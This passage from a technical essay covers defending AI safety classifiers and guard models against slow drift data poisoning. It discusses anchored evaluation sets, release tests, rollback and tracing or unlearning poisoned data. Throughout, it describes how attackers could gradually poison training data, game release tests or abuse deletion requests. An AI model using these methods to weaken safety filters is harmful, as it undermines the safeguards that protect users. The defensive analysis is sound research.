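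Attackers can still use evasion, and a model that stays the same gives them time to find inputs it misjudges. The policy can also drift, because staff may add one reasonable exception after another in response to complaints, appeals or statistics, all of which attackers can influence. Spammers allegedly used misleading statistics this way at Hotmail. If the policy includes example cases from recent traffic, attackers can try to get their own content chosen as an example.

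A large model that reads a policy for every input is more expensive to run than a small classifier, so an operator may use the large one only to label training data for the small one, as TikTok does. Retraining the small classifier then exposes it to poisoning again.

### The price in honest adaptation

How much slower learning reduces accuracy depends on how quickly a topic changes, and an average can hide this. Before testing their vote, Wang and Feizi measured the accuracy of a single headline classifier trained on either the latest month or the latest 12 months.

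| Category | Latest month | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Older data hardly changed the overall result, but accuracy on world news fell by more than half. Accuracy on travel and college headlines improved, probably because those topics changed less and the classifier benefited from more examples. Jailbreaks and scams may behave more like world news, so an operator should measure how much a defence reduces accuracy on each kind of harm separately.

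For a safety classifier, the delay can be worse than these numbers. Suppose a new jailbreak appears and only classifiers trained afterwards recognise it. In a vote among 24 monthly classifiers, 13 would have to learn the jailbreak before the system blocked it, which would take more than a year. With weekly classifiers it would take 13 weeks, but an attacker would also need only 13 weeks to control the vote.

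The operator can avoid part of this trade-off by treating the two directions of change differently. A slow drift attack makes the classifier accept more, so the operator could let it start blocking a confirmed new attack within hours but require a long vote before it accepts anything it used to block. Attackers might then poison the training data to make the classifier quickly start blocking harmless content, and honest corrections of false positives could take months. Anthropic, for example, would have had to wait a long time to unblock harmless biology questions. A person could approve urgent corrections like these, which would use scarce reviewing time better than checking every new example.

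## Anchored evaluation sets and release tests

Limits on training data and on the size of updates make each poisoned update less harmful, but small losses can still add up. To measure the total loss, an operator can test every version on an anchored evaluation set, which is a set of labelled examples that are kept out of training and that outsiders cannot influence. The operator also needs a release test, which sets the scores a new version must reach before it replaces the deployed one. A badly designed release test can approve every step of a slow drift attack even if the examples and labels in the evaluation set are sound.

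### What the set contains and who controls it

Bursztein wanted every version of a classifier to pass a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content. To compare a new version with the old one, he suggested a dark launch, in which the new version runs on the same live traffic without affecting users.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of this kind that Pinterest keeps. Policy specialists label the items and settle disagreements. Nobody can change a version of the set after its release, and each label refers to a particular version of the policy. The set deliberately contains more rare content and edge cases than ordinary traffic does. To find gaps, software sorts images into 256 broad visual groups and counts how many groups the set covers.

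Language models can label items more cheaply than experts. In Pinterest's tests on adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 22.5 percentage points more of the violating items than a single non-expert reviewer did, but it also wrongly flagged 47.7 points more of the acceptable ones. Newer models are probably better, but if the same model labels both the training data and the test set, the classifier can learn the model's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them.

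Examples near the decision boundary give the earliest warning of slow drift, because a scam that scores 0.99 may stay blocked long after the classifier has started to accept subtler ones. Recording scores as well as verdicts also helps, because with a threshold of 0.8, a scam whose score has fallen from 0.95 to 0.82 still counts as caught. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related problem, in which an updated model still classifies an input correctly but has become easier to fool with a modified version of it.

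The people who train the classifier should not be able to edit the evaluation set, because a developer whose release fails by three disputed items has a motive to relabel them. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, which presents a system for testing each new version of a model, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) distinguish the team that supplies the test data from the team that develops the model, though they acknowledge that in practice the two may be the same people. For a safety classifier under attack, separate teams are worth the extra staff. Nobody should copy the test items into the training data either, because the classifier could memorise them and still miss similar inputs.

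### Comparing with the last version and with the first

Suppose a classifier starts with a recall of 95% and loses half a percentage point at every update. The operator tests each version on 1,000 harmful items. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The operator rejects a version if its recall has fallen by more than 1.4 points (two standard errors). The table shows the expected results of comparing each version with the previous one or with the original recall of 95%.

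| Updates | Recall | Fall since previous version | Fall since original | Fall since original, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 93.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 85.0% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

Each update passes the comparison with the previous version, although by the twentieth update the classifier misses three times as many harmful items as at the start. A version will occasionally fail this comparison by chance, but if the operator retrains and tests again, the new version will probably pass. The comparison with the original level shows a clear fall after about four updates. A fixed reference window has the same advantage for unlabelled traffic, but the labels in an evaluation set also show that the change is for the worse.

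*Production ML systems*, a page from a Google online course, warns that checking a model only against its previous version may miss a slow decline over several versions, and advises developers to require a fixed minimum score as well. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, recommends both kinds of limit for each important part of the data. For example, the error for one group must stay below 5% and must rise by less than 1% from the previous release. The paper gives the example of a model whose overall accuracy improves by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

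An attack on a single topic can go unnoticed in the same way. If the 1,000 harmful items cover 20 topics equally, a drop in recall from 95% to 55% on one topic lowers overall recall by only two points. A separate limit for each topic would reveal this drop, but with 50 items per topic the standard error is about three points, so the most important topics need more items.

Medical regulators face a similar problem, which they call "bio-creep", when they approve a series of drugs or devices, each slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep with a diagnostic classifier whose developer kept proposing changes. Each change lowered either recall or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and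 the developer alternated which one fell. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved.

When the rule compared each proposal with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates, and recall fell from 79% to 72%. When proposals had to pass the comparison with every version approved so far, the rule approved about one update, and recall ended at 78%.

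Comparing only with the original version worked equally well in that simulation but badly in another, where the classifier first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Recall started at 70% and ended at 75% under this rule, compared with 80% under the rule that used all approved versions, because the original was so poor that almost any version passed the comparison. An operator should therefore raise the required score when the classifier improves, and never lower it automatically.

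### How many items the test needs

Two versions tested on the same items are much easier to compare than two versions tested on different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Let b be the share of harmful items that the old version caught and the new one misses, and c the share that the old version missed and the new one catches. Recall has then fallen by b − c, and the standard error of this fall on n items is

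√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Items that the classifier versions label the same way don't contribute to the drop in score, so a set with many very easy or very hard items produces less noise than one might expect.

The next table gives the approximate number of harmful items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that recall starts at 95% and that the new version catches 1% of items that the old one missed.

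| Loss of recall | Different items for each version | Same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 24,600 per version | 6,200 |
| 1 point | 6,400 per version | 1,850 |
| 2 points | 1,740 per version | 610 |

An operator could therefore detect each half-point step with about 6,200 harmful items. But the attacker could take smaller steps, and the number of items required would soon become impractical. Comparing each new version with the original avoids this problem, because the total loss keeps growing whatever the size of the steps.

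These calculations assume that the items are independent, but jailbreak collections often include many variants of the same prompt. If the 1,000 items are ten rewrites each of 100 jailbreaks, and all rewrites of a jailbreak get the same verdict, the set contains only 100 independent tests. The standard error rises to 2.2 points, and the fall after four updates can no longer be distinguished from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) states that even with a few thousand items, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise.

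Averages also don't show which items changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues found that after an update, detectors missed as much as 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught. This can happen even when average performance improves.

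The negative flips in those experiments occurred without an attacker, so a rule against all negative flips would block most legitimate updates. But if a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful items, a 3% flip rate produces only about 30 flips, which one person can read in an hour. Flips from ordinary retraining are likely to be scattered, while flips from an attack should cluster around one topic or style. The operator can also choose a few dozen items that every version must catch, such as requests for help with a weapon.

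Ghiani and colleagues reduced negative flips by up to half by penalising the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. This may be risky under a slow drift attack, because the old model may already be poisoned, and the penalty would then help preserve some of its mistakes.

### Sangfor's release rule

Ming and colleagues give the rule that Sangfor's SESG system uses to release a new guard model. The new version must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on each earlier threat may be at most five points lower than the deployed version's. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system treats this as a bad failure and goes back to writing examples.

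Because the rule compares earlier threats only with the deployed version, it would allow losses to add up. A score of 97 on gambling could fall to 92, 87 and 82 in three successive releases, and each release would pass. The published scores show no such slide:

| Threat | F1 when first learned | Lowest F1 since | F1 in the sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese jailbreaks | 96.65 | 95.23 | 96.24 |
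| Misinformation about territory | 98.98 | 98.85 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.21 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 98.61 | 98.20 | 98.20 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 98.44 | 97.87 | 97.87 |

Each version is trained on all the examples the system has kept, so it is unlikely to forget an earlier threat. The scores are also weak evidence about poisoning, since a poisoned example would stay in the training data too. Some of the tests are small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless items, so a single error changes the score by about 0.4 points.

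Sangfor could close the gap by requiring a score of at least 95 on every earlier threat as well as on the new one. All the versions published in these six rounds would have passed this stricter test.

A minimum F1 score would still leave a weakness, because a slow drift attack tends to increase missed harm while reducing false positives, and F1 combines the two. Sangfor's gambling test has 357 harmful and 399 harmless items. Suppose one version misses 4 harmful items and blocks 14 harmless ones, while a later version misses 18 and blocks none. F1 falls only from 97.5 to 97.4, but recall falls from 98.9% to 95.0%. With no false positives, a model could miss 34 harmful items and still have an F1 of 95. Separate limits for recall and false positives would prevent a drop in one from being hidden by an improvement in the other.

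The rule also leaves out general safety benchmarks, although Ming and colleagues track six of them. The score on an OpenAI moderation benchmark fell by four points after the update that trained the model on gambling, then recovered most of the loss in the next update. Even if the rule had covered this benchmark, the drop would have been within the five-point limit.

### Harms that the set does not cover

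An attacker who targets a kind of harm that is missing from the evaluation set can pass any release test based on that set. A dark launch can help because it uses live traffic, so nobody has to anticipate the harm. But Bursztein's version compares the new classifier only with the previous one, so it misses slow drift, as the stepwise test does. If the operator also runs a year-old version on a sample of traffic, the accumulated change will be visible.

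A release test should examine the inputs that the old version blocked and the new one accepts. Renggli and colleagues point out that counting disagreements between two models requires no labels, and that finding out which model is more accurate requires labels only where they disagree. If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 prompts, people need to check at most 500. Many of the newly accepted prompts will be harmless ones that the old version blocked by mistake. A group of harmful prompts among them would be good evidence of a problem, whether or not an attacker caused it. This comparison misses harmful prompts that both versions accept. Finding those requires labelling a random sample of accepted traffic or searching for new attacks.

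### Leaks and repeated use

Sangfor has published the test sets for its six threats, along with three built from other researchers' attacks. Other developers can use them to test their guard models on recent threats, but attackers can also see which topics and phrasings the company has tested and could poison the model on neighbouring topics instead. Public test items can also end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate their scores. An operator who publishes a set should keep another one private for release decisions.

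Even a private set gradually leaks information to the people who use it. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates, each with a true recall of 93%, and the release test requires 94% on 1,000 harmful items. Each candidate has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. Real candidates resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but picking the candidate with the best score still favours those that happen to suit the test items. The same happens when a developer keeps adjusting a failed version until it passes.

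Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit this effect by revealing less about the hidden test data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result that developers submit from the training data with the same result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developers learn only that. If they differ, the developers get the hidden-data result with random noise added. The paper proves that developers can then reuse one hidden set for a very large number of checks, provided the disagreements are not too frequent.

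A safety classifier may not meet that condition. Poisoned training data differ from the test data, and an anchored set full of rare harms deliberately differs from ordinary traffic, so disagreements could be frequent and soon use up the hidden set. The set should last longer if developers learn as little as possible about each test, ideally only whether the version passed.

Renggli and colleagues calculated what even that costs. To estimate a model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of error δ, for H successive versions, their basic method needs

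(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) items if developers never see the results

(H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) items if they learn whether each version passed

Tests need more items when developers see the results, because H pass-or-fail results can form 2^H different sequences, and developers might respond differently to each one. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a reliability of 99.99%, testing a single version takes about 46,000 labelled items. Testing 32 versions takes 63,000 if the results stay hidden and 157,000 if developers see them. If successive versions differ on at most 10% of items, comparing them with the same precision takes 29,000 or 67,000 items, respectively. By labelling only the items on which versions disagree, staff could test one version a day with about 2,200 new labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label.

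Their system raises an alarm when developers have used a test set too often. The operator then supplies a new one and can give the old one to the developers. But detecting slow drift requires a lasting reference, and a set that the operator replaces every month cannot show what has changed in a year. An operator could therefore keep two sets. Developers would use a working set for every release and replace it regularly, while a separate team would test the deployed version on a permanent core set a few times a year and keep the details to itself. If the team has to show developers some core items to explain a failure, it should stop counting those items as hidden.

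### Refreshing the set

A test set that never changes becomes less useful as new attacks appear. The Google course advises developers to update the test data when live data have changed, and to require the same score as before. But the same score is a lower standard if the new set is easier. If the required recall is 95%, a drifted classifier that catches 90% of the old items and 95% of the new, easier ones would pass, and the switch would hide a five-point loss on the old items. Before switching, the operator should test the current version and several earlier ones on both sets. If last year's version catches 99% of the new items and the current version catches only 95%, that is a warning of drift.

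Adding items to an anchored evaluation set is safer than replacing them. *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers can bring back old malware, or slightly modified copies, once a detector trained only on recent files has forgotten it. An old jailbreak may look obsolete because the classifier still blocks it. Developers can put new items in a separate group and set its required score when the classifier first learns to handle them.

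Policy changes are harder to handle because they make some of the old labels wrong. The *Case as Judge* benchmark is built from 50,000 posts on the Chinese platform RedNotes, and policy revisions changed the labels of 10,000 of them. A change of that size could easily hide an attack that lowers recall by two points. The benchmark keeps both the old and the new labels. Pinterest's specialists likewise relabel existing items under a new policy and examine which labels changed.

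Tian and colleagues then judge moderators and models only by the new labels. They argue that this would detect a decline on rules that are still valid, because the overall score would fall, but improvement on the changed rules could cancel out that decline. It would be better to report separate scores for posts with changed and unchanged labels. The 40,000 RedNotes posts with unchanged labels, for example, could still be used to check whether a classifier is worse than it was before the revision.

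The experts' standards can drift too, especially if they see more and more borderline content or know what the current classifier decided. An operator can hide the classifier's decisions from them and mix previously labeled items into each new batch. If the experts relabel 100 items previously labeled harmful under an unchanged policy and now call eight of them acceptable, their standard has loosened, and the operator should investigate before the experts label more items.

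Outsiders also have some influence over which new items are chosen. Pinterest takes candidates from user reports and from samples of its content, then favours those that least resemble the existing set. This fills gaps efficiently, but an attacker could submit many strange, harmless posts to use up the experts' time, or get accomplices to report everything except the harm the attacker wants to hide. Random samples and attacks written by the operator's own staff are harder to manipulate, so each refresh should include a guaranteed number of both.

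## Rollback and recovery after poisoning

When a test shows that a deployed classifier has started to accept harmful inputs, the operator can reload an earlier version or rebuild the classifier from data that still seem trustworthy. Researchers have also tried to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, so far with poor results. A slow drift attack makes all of these methods harder because nobody knows when the attack began, and every version since then has learned from some of the attacker's data.

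### What to keep

An operator can only roll back to a version it has kept, and storage is rarely an obstacle. Sangfor's guard model has 1.7 billion parameters and takes up about 3.4 gigabytes at the precision the company trains in, so a year of weekly versions would need less than 180 gigabytes. Operators should save each version with its threshold and test results, including its score on every item.

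For each training example, the operator should record when it arrived, which account or customer it came from, which model versions were trained on it, and who or what assigned its label. The label's source is easy to neglect, but if version 45 turns out to be poisoned, every label it assigned is suspect, even on posts by people who had nothing to do with the attack. Privacy laws may require the operator to delete some of these examples, in which case a rebuilt version will differ slightly from the original.

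### Reloading a safe version

In Kloft and Laskov's model, an operator who sees too many false positives reloads a safe state and switches off learning for a while. The safe state is the detector's original centre, which Kloft and Laskov assume is clean.

Without the pause, the attacker could start again immediately. But the operator has to use the pause to find and exclude the attacker's data, because an attacker who keeps the same share of the training data will make the same progress once learning resumes. An attacker could also exploit the pause by causing false alarms to trigger a rollback, then using a new attack that the frozen detector can't learn.

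A rise in false positives is a natural trigger for pausing learning in a centroid detector, which rejects more harmless inputs as its centre moves. A moderation filter that becomes more permissive usually blocks fewer harmless inputs, so it might never set off this trigger. The operator should instead pause learning in such a filter when its recall on the anchored evaluation set falls below a fixed limit.

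### Finding out when the attack began

A slow attack, unlike a sudden one, leaves no clear boundary between good versions and bad ones. Suppose an operator retrains a filter every week and compares each version only with the previous one. Twice a year, a separate team tests the deployed version on a fixed set of 1,000 harmful items. Recall was 95.0% at update 26 and is 88.5% at update 52, so the fall began at some point in the last six months.

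The team can narrow this down by running the stored versions on the same 1,000 items, which takes some computing time but no new labels.

| Version | Recall on the fixed set |
|---|---|
| 26 | 95.0% |
| 33 | 95.2% |
| 39 | 94.9% |
| 40 | 94.6% |
| 42 | 93.4% |
| 44 | 92.6% |
| 48 | 90.4% |
| 52 | 88.5% |

Version 40 misses four more items than version 26, which could easily be chance, but version 42 misses 16 more, which probably isn't. From version 44 to version 52, recall fell by about half a point per update. At that rate, the total loss of 6.5 points took 13 updates, which puts the start of the decline at update 40.

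Checking which items changed can make the date more precise. If nearly all the newly missed items concern one topic, and the set has 100 items on it, recall on that topic fell by about five points per update. Near the start of the fall, chance would move a score on 100 items by only two or three points. The team picked this topic because its results looked bad, so it should confirm the fall on fresh items.

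The attack may have started weeks before recall fell, because scores can slide for that long before any verdict changes. If the scores on the affected topic began to slide at update 33, version 39 is already partly poisoned, and version 32 is a safer choice. The first poisoned examples may have arrived even earlier. The team should also check what else changed around the time recall fell, because a new machine labeller introduced at update 40 could have caused the same fall without any attacker.

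### What the older version would miss

Even if version 39 is clean, rolling back to it discards what the classifier learned from legitimate data over the following 13 weeks. Suppose version 39 catches 95% of older attacks but only 70% of those that first appeared after its release, while version 52 catches 88.5% of the older attacks and 96% of the newer ones. The better choice then depends on how common the newer attacks are.

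| New attacks as a share of harmful traffic | Missed by version 39 | Missed by version 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 9.3% |

These averages make version 52 look better than it is, because an attacker who has spent months opening a gap will presumably send more harmful material through it. However, restoring version 39 would bring back any false positives that staff have fixed since its release.

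Old versions become outdated at very different rates. Chen, Ding and Wagner, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on a year of data and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Piet and colleagues' frozen jailbreak detector still caught most attacks after nine months.

Some old versions of a classifier cannot represent new features of their inputs. Many Android malware detectors, for example, look for a fixed list of strings, such as permissions and web addresses, chosen during training. In the data used in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a list of 10,000 strings covered 28% of a typical app's strings in the training year and 27% afterwards. Coverage barely fell even though 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year, presumably because most new strings were rare.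 But if a new string is the only sign of an attack, changing an old detector's threshold will not make it detect the attack.

An operator can run both versions and block whatever either one blocks. Version 52 catches the newer attacks, while version 39 covers the topic on which version 52 has become too permissive. If the two versions wrongly block 0.5% and 0.3% of harmless inputs, the pair wrongly blocks at most 0.8%. Using version 39 only for the affected topic would block fewer harmless inputs and save computation.

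A new style of jailbreak on the poisoned topic could still get past both versions, version 39 because of the style and version 52 because of the topic. Staff could review such inputs by hand for a while, or check them with a model that is given a written policy. They could also retrain version 39 on confirmed examples of the newer attacks. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a few captured examples of each attack might be enough.

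### Rebuilding from the base model

Running two versions gives the operator time to build a clean replacement. SESG, Sangfor's system, makes this easier because it trains every new version from the original base model. Ming and colleagues point out that the company can therefore discard a bad round with "no residue carried forward". In systems that continue training from the previous version, each version starts from the last one's weights, so operators have to return to an old version and repeat the later updates without the suspect data.

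However, starting from the base model removes the poisoning only from the weights. SESG reuses the examples it has kept, so a poisoned batch from round three would enter training again at the next update, even if the operator had reloaded the second version. The operator also has to remove the batch from the kept examples.

Other parts of the system can also preserve a mistake. SESG checks labels using written instructions for each threat, which it stores and reuses if the threat returns. If poisoned evidence had made those instructions too lenient, SESG would keep approving wrong labels even after the operator deleted the poisoned examples. A complete rollback has to restore everything that earlier versions or their data helped to produce, including labels, instructions and novelty thresholds.

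Sangfor can at least identify the examples from a bad round, but in a filter that learns from traffic, the poison may be spread over many updates and mixed with honest posts. One solution is to relabel by hand every post on the affected topic since the suspected start of the attack. If the filter learns from 100,000 posts a week and 2% of them concern that topic, this means relabeling 26,000 posts from update 40 onwards. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 220 hours. Starting from update 33 would raise this to about 330 hours, which is expensive but probably worth it if the start date is uncertain.

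Relabelling corrects wrong labels but would not remove correctly labelled poison, like the harmless advice about watching what you buy in Barreno and colleagues' example. To find that kind of poison, the operator has to work out which training examples caused the bad verdicts.

### Tracing the poisoned data

Testing examples one by one rarely works, because poisoning usually depends on many examples acting together. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests them in groups. The method starts from one misclassified input and splits the training examples into two clusters by how each affects the model's parameters. It then approximately removes one cluster's influence by training the model to be undecided about those examples. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, the method rules out that cluster as the cause. It repeats this on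 the remaining examples until it can't rule out any more.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the tracing method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The search took about an hour for a malware classifier trained on 600,000 files. Attempts to evade the tracing lowered these rates by less than four percentage points. In one test, the poisoned examples it missed contributed little to the attack. Removing only those lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

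These results are impressive, but slow drift would be a harder test. The method depends on poisoned and honest examples affecting the model in clearly different ways, and a patient attacker's posts may closely resemble honest borderline ones. Under self-labelling, the search could also lead to innocent people whose posts the poisoned classifier mislabelled. Operators should therefore use the search to decide what to exclude from training, but its output alone is not sufficient grounds for banning anyone.

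Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, argue that clustering fails when the poison looks harmless. Their system, CodeTracer, traces unsafe suggestions from code-completion models back to the training data. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in a reported suggestion. The system then searches the training data for similar code, and the language model judges whether each result is unsafe in the same way. In most tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones, and they report consistently high accuracy across ten attacks.

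CodeTracer needs no records of the training process except the data, which makes it more practical for large models. But it assumes that every poisoned example contains the unsafe behaviour, and slow drift can violate this assumption because each example may be acceptable on its own. It also assumes that users report bad outputs honestly, which the Hotmail case gives reason to doubt.

It may be easier to trace accounts than individual examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for systems in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. After someone finds a misclassified input, the method identifies the participants who poisoned the model, and it worked on five datasets. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically need information stored during training,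 so an operator would have to start collecting it before an attack.

### Removing poison from a trained model

Once the operator has found the poisoned examples, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model without them. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the trained model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave each of eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. In tests on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model, no method matched retraining against all the attacks.

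Some recovery methods did well against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the other images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method typically failed against attacks meant to get particular inputs misclassified, which is closer to what a slow drift attacker wants. Three other methods reduced the classifier to random guessing.

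Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model farther than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move it in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data doesn't bring it back. This makes the centroid results less reassuring, because honest data pull a classifier back only if they include examples that contradict what the attacker taught it.

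Later work confirms that results vary widely. In *MUBox* (2025), two methods preserved an image classifier's accuracy but removed almost none of the poison's effect, while another made the classifier give the same answer for every input. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could conclude that the first two methods had worked.

Operators will also rarely find all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods get worse rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad examples. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even full retraining can fail in this situation because the missed examples are still in the training data, and if they share a pattern, a few are enough to teach it again. Random labelling errors do less harm because each one affects little beyond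 itself. Slow drift poison probably behaves more like a shared pattern, since all of it pushes the classifier the same way.

Their own method, REM, adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of the bad examples into those neurons, and then removes or disables them. It was the only method they tested that worked well across all their image tasks, including cases where they had identified just 10% of the bad examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, address the even worse case where the operator no longer has the training data. Their method uses a small set of examples with similar corruption to estimate how the original corruption changed the model, then reverses that change. It nearly eliminated backdoors, but an operator would have to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

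Both methods are promising for large models that are expensive to retrain. They matter less for a small guard model, because Sangfor can train a new version in about six hours, which is less time than it takes to find the poison.

Deleting training data can even be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who submits poisoned examples along with others that mask their effect, then asks the operator to delete the masking examples. The poison takes effect at the next retraining. Operators should therefore run the full release test after deleting data, even when the request looks routine.

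### Waiting for honest data to repair the damage

Some classifiers recover without anyone finding the poison, because they keep learning from new, correctly labelled examples. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware*, measured how long this takes. They trained three types of malware classifier on apps from 2014, with some labels reversed, and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. During the test period, the classifiers retrained on correct labels for the apps they were least certain about. The researchers compared each classifier with an otherwise identical, unpoisoned one.

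On average, the poisoned classifiers took nine months to come within 0.05 of the clean ones' F1 scores. Recovery was not always stable. The researchers' measure of stability averaged 70% at that margin and 53% at 0.01. More poison delayed recovery, even when the classifiers received many new labels.

Nine months is a long time to leave a safety classifier partly broken, and a slow drift attacker would probably keep adding poison during the recovery. Choosing uncertain examples for labelling could also miss the damage. If the classifier has become confident that a certain kind of scam is harmless, it will not select those scams for a person to check. An operator using this kind of recovery should also have people label a random sample of what the classifier accepts.
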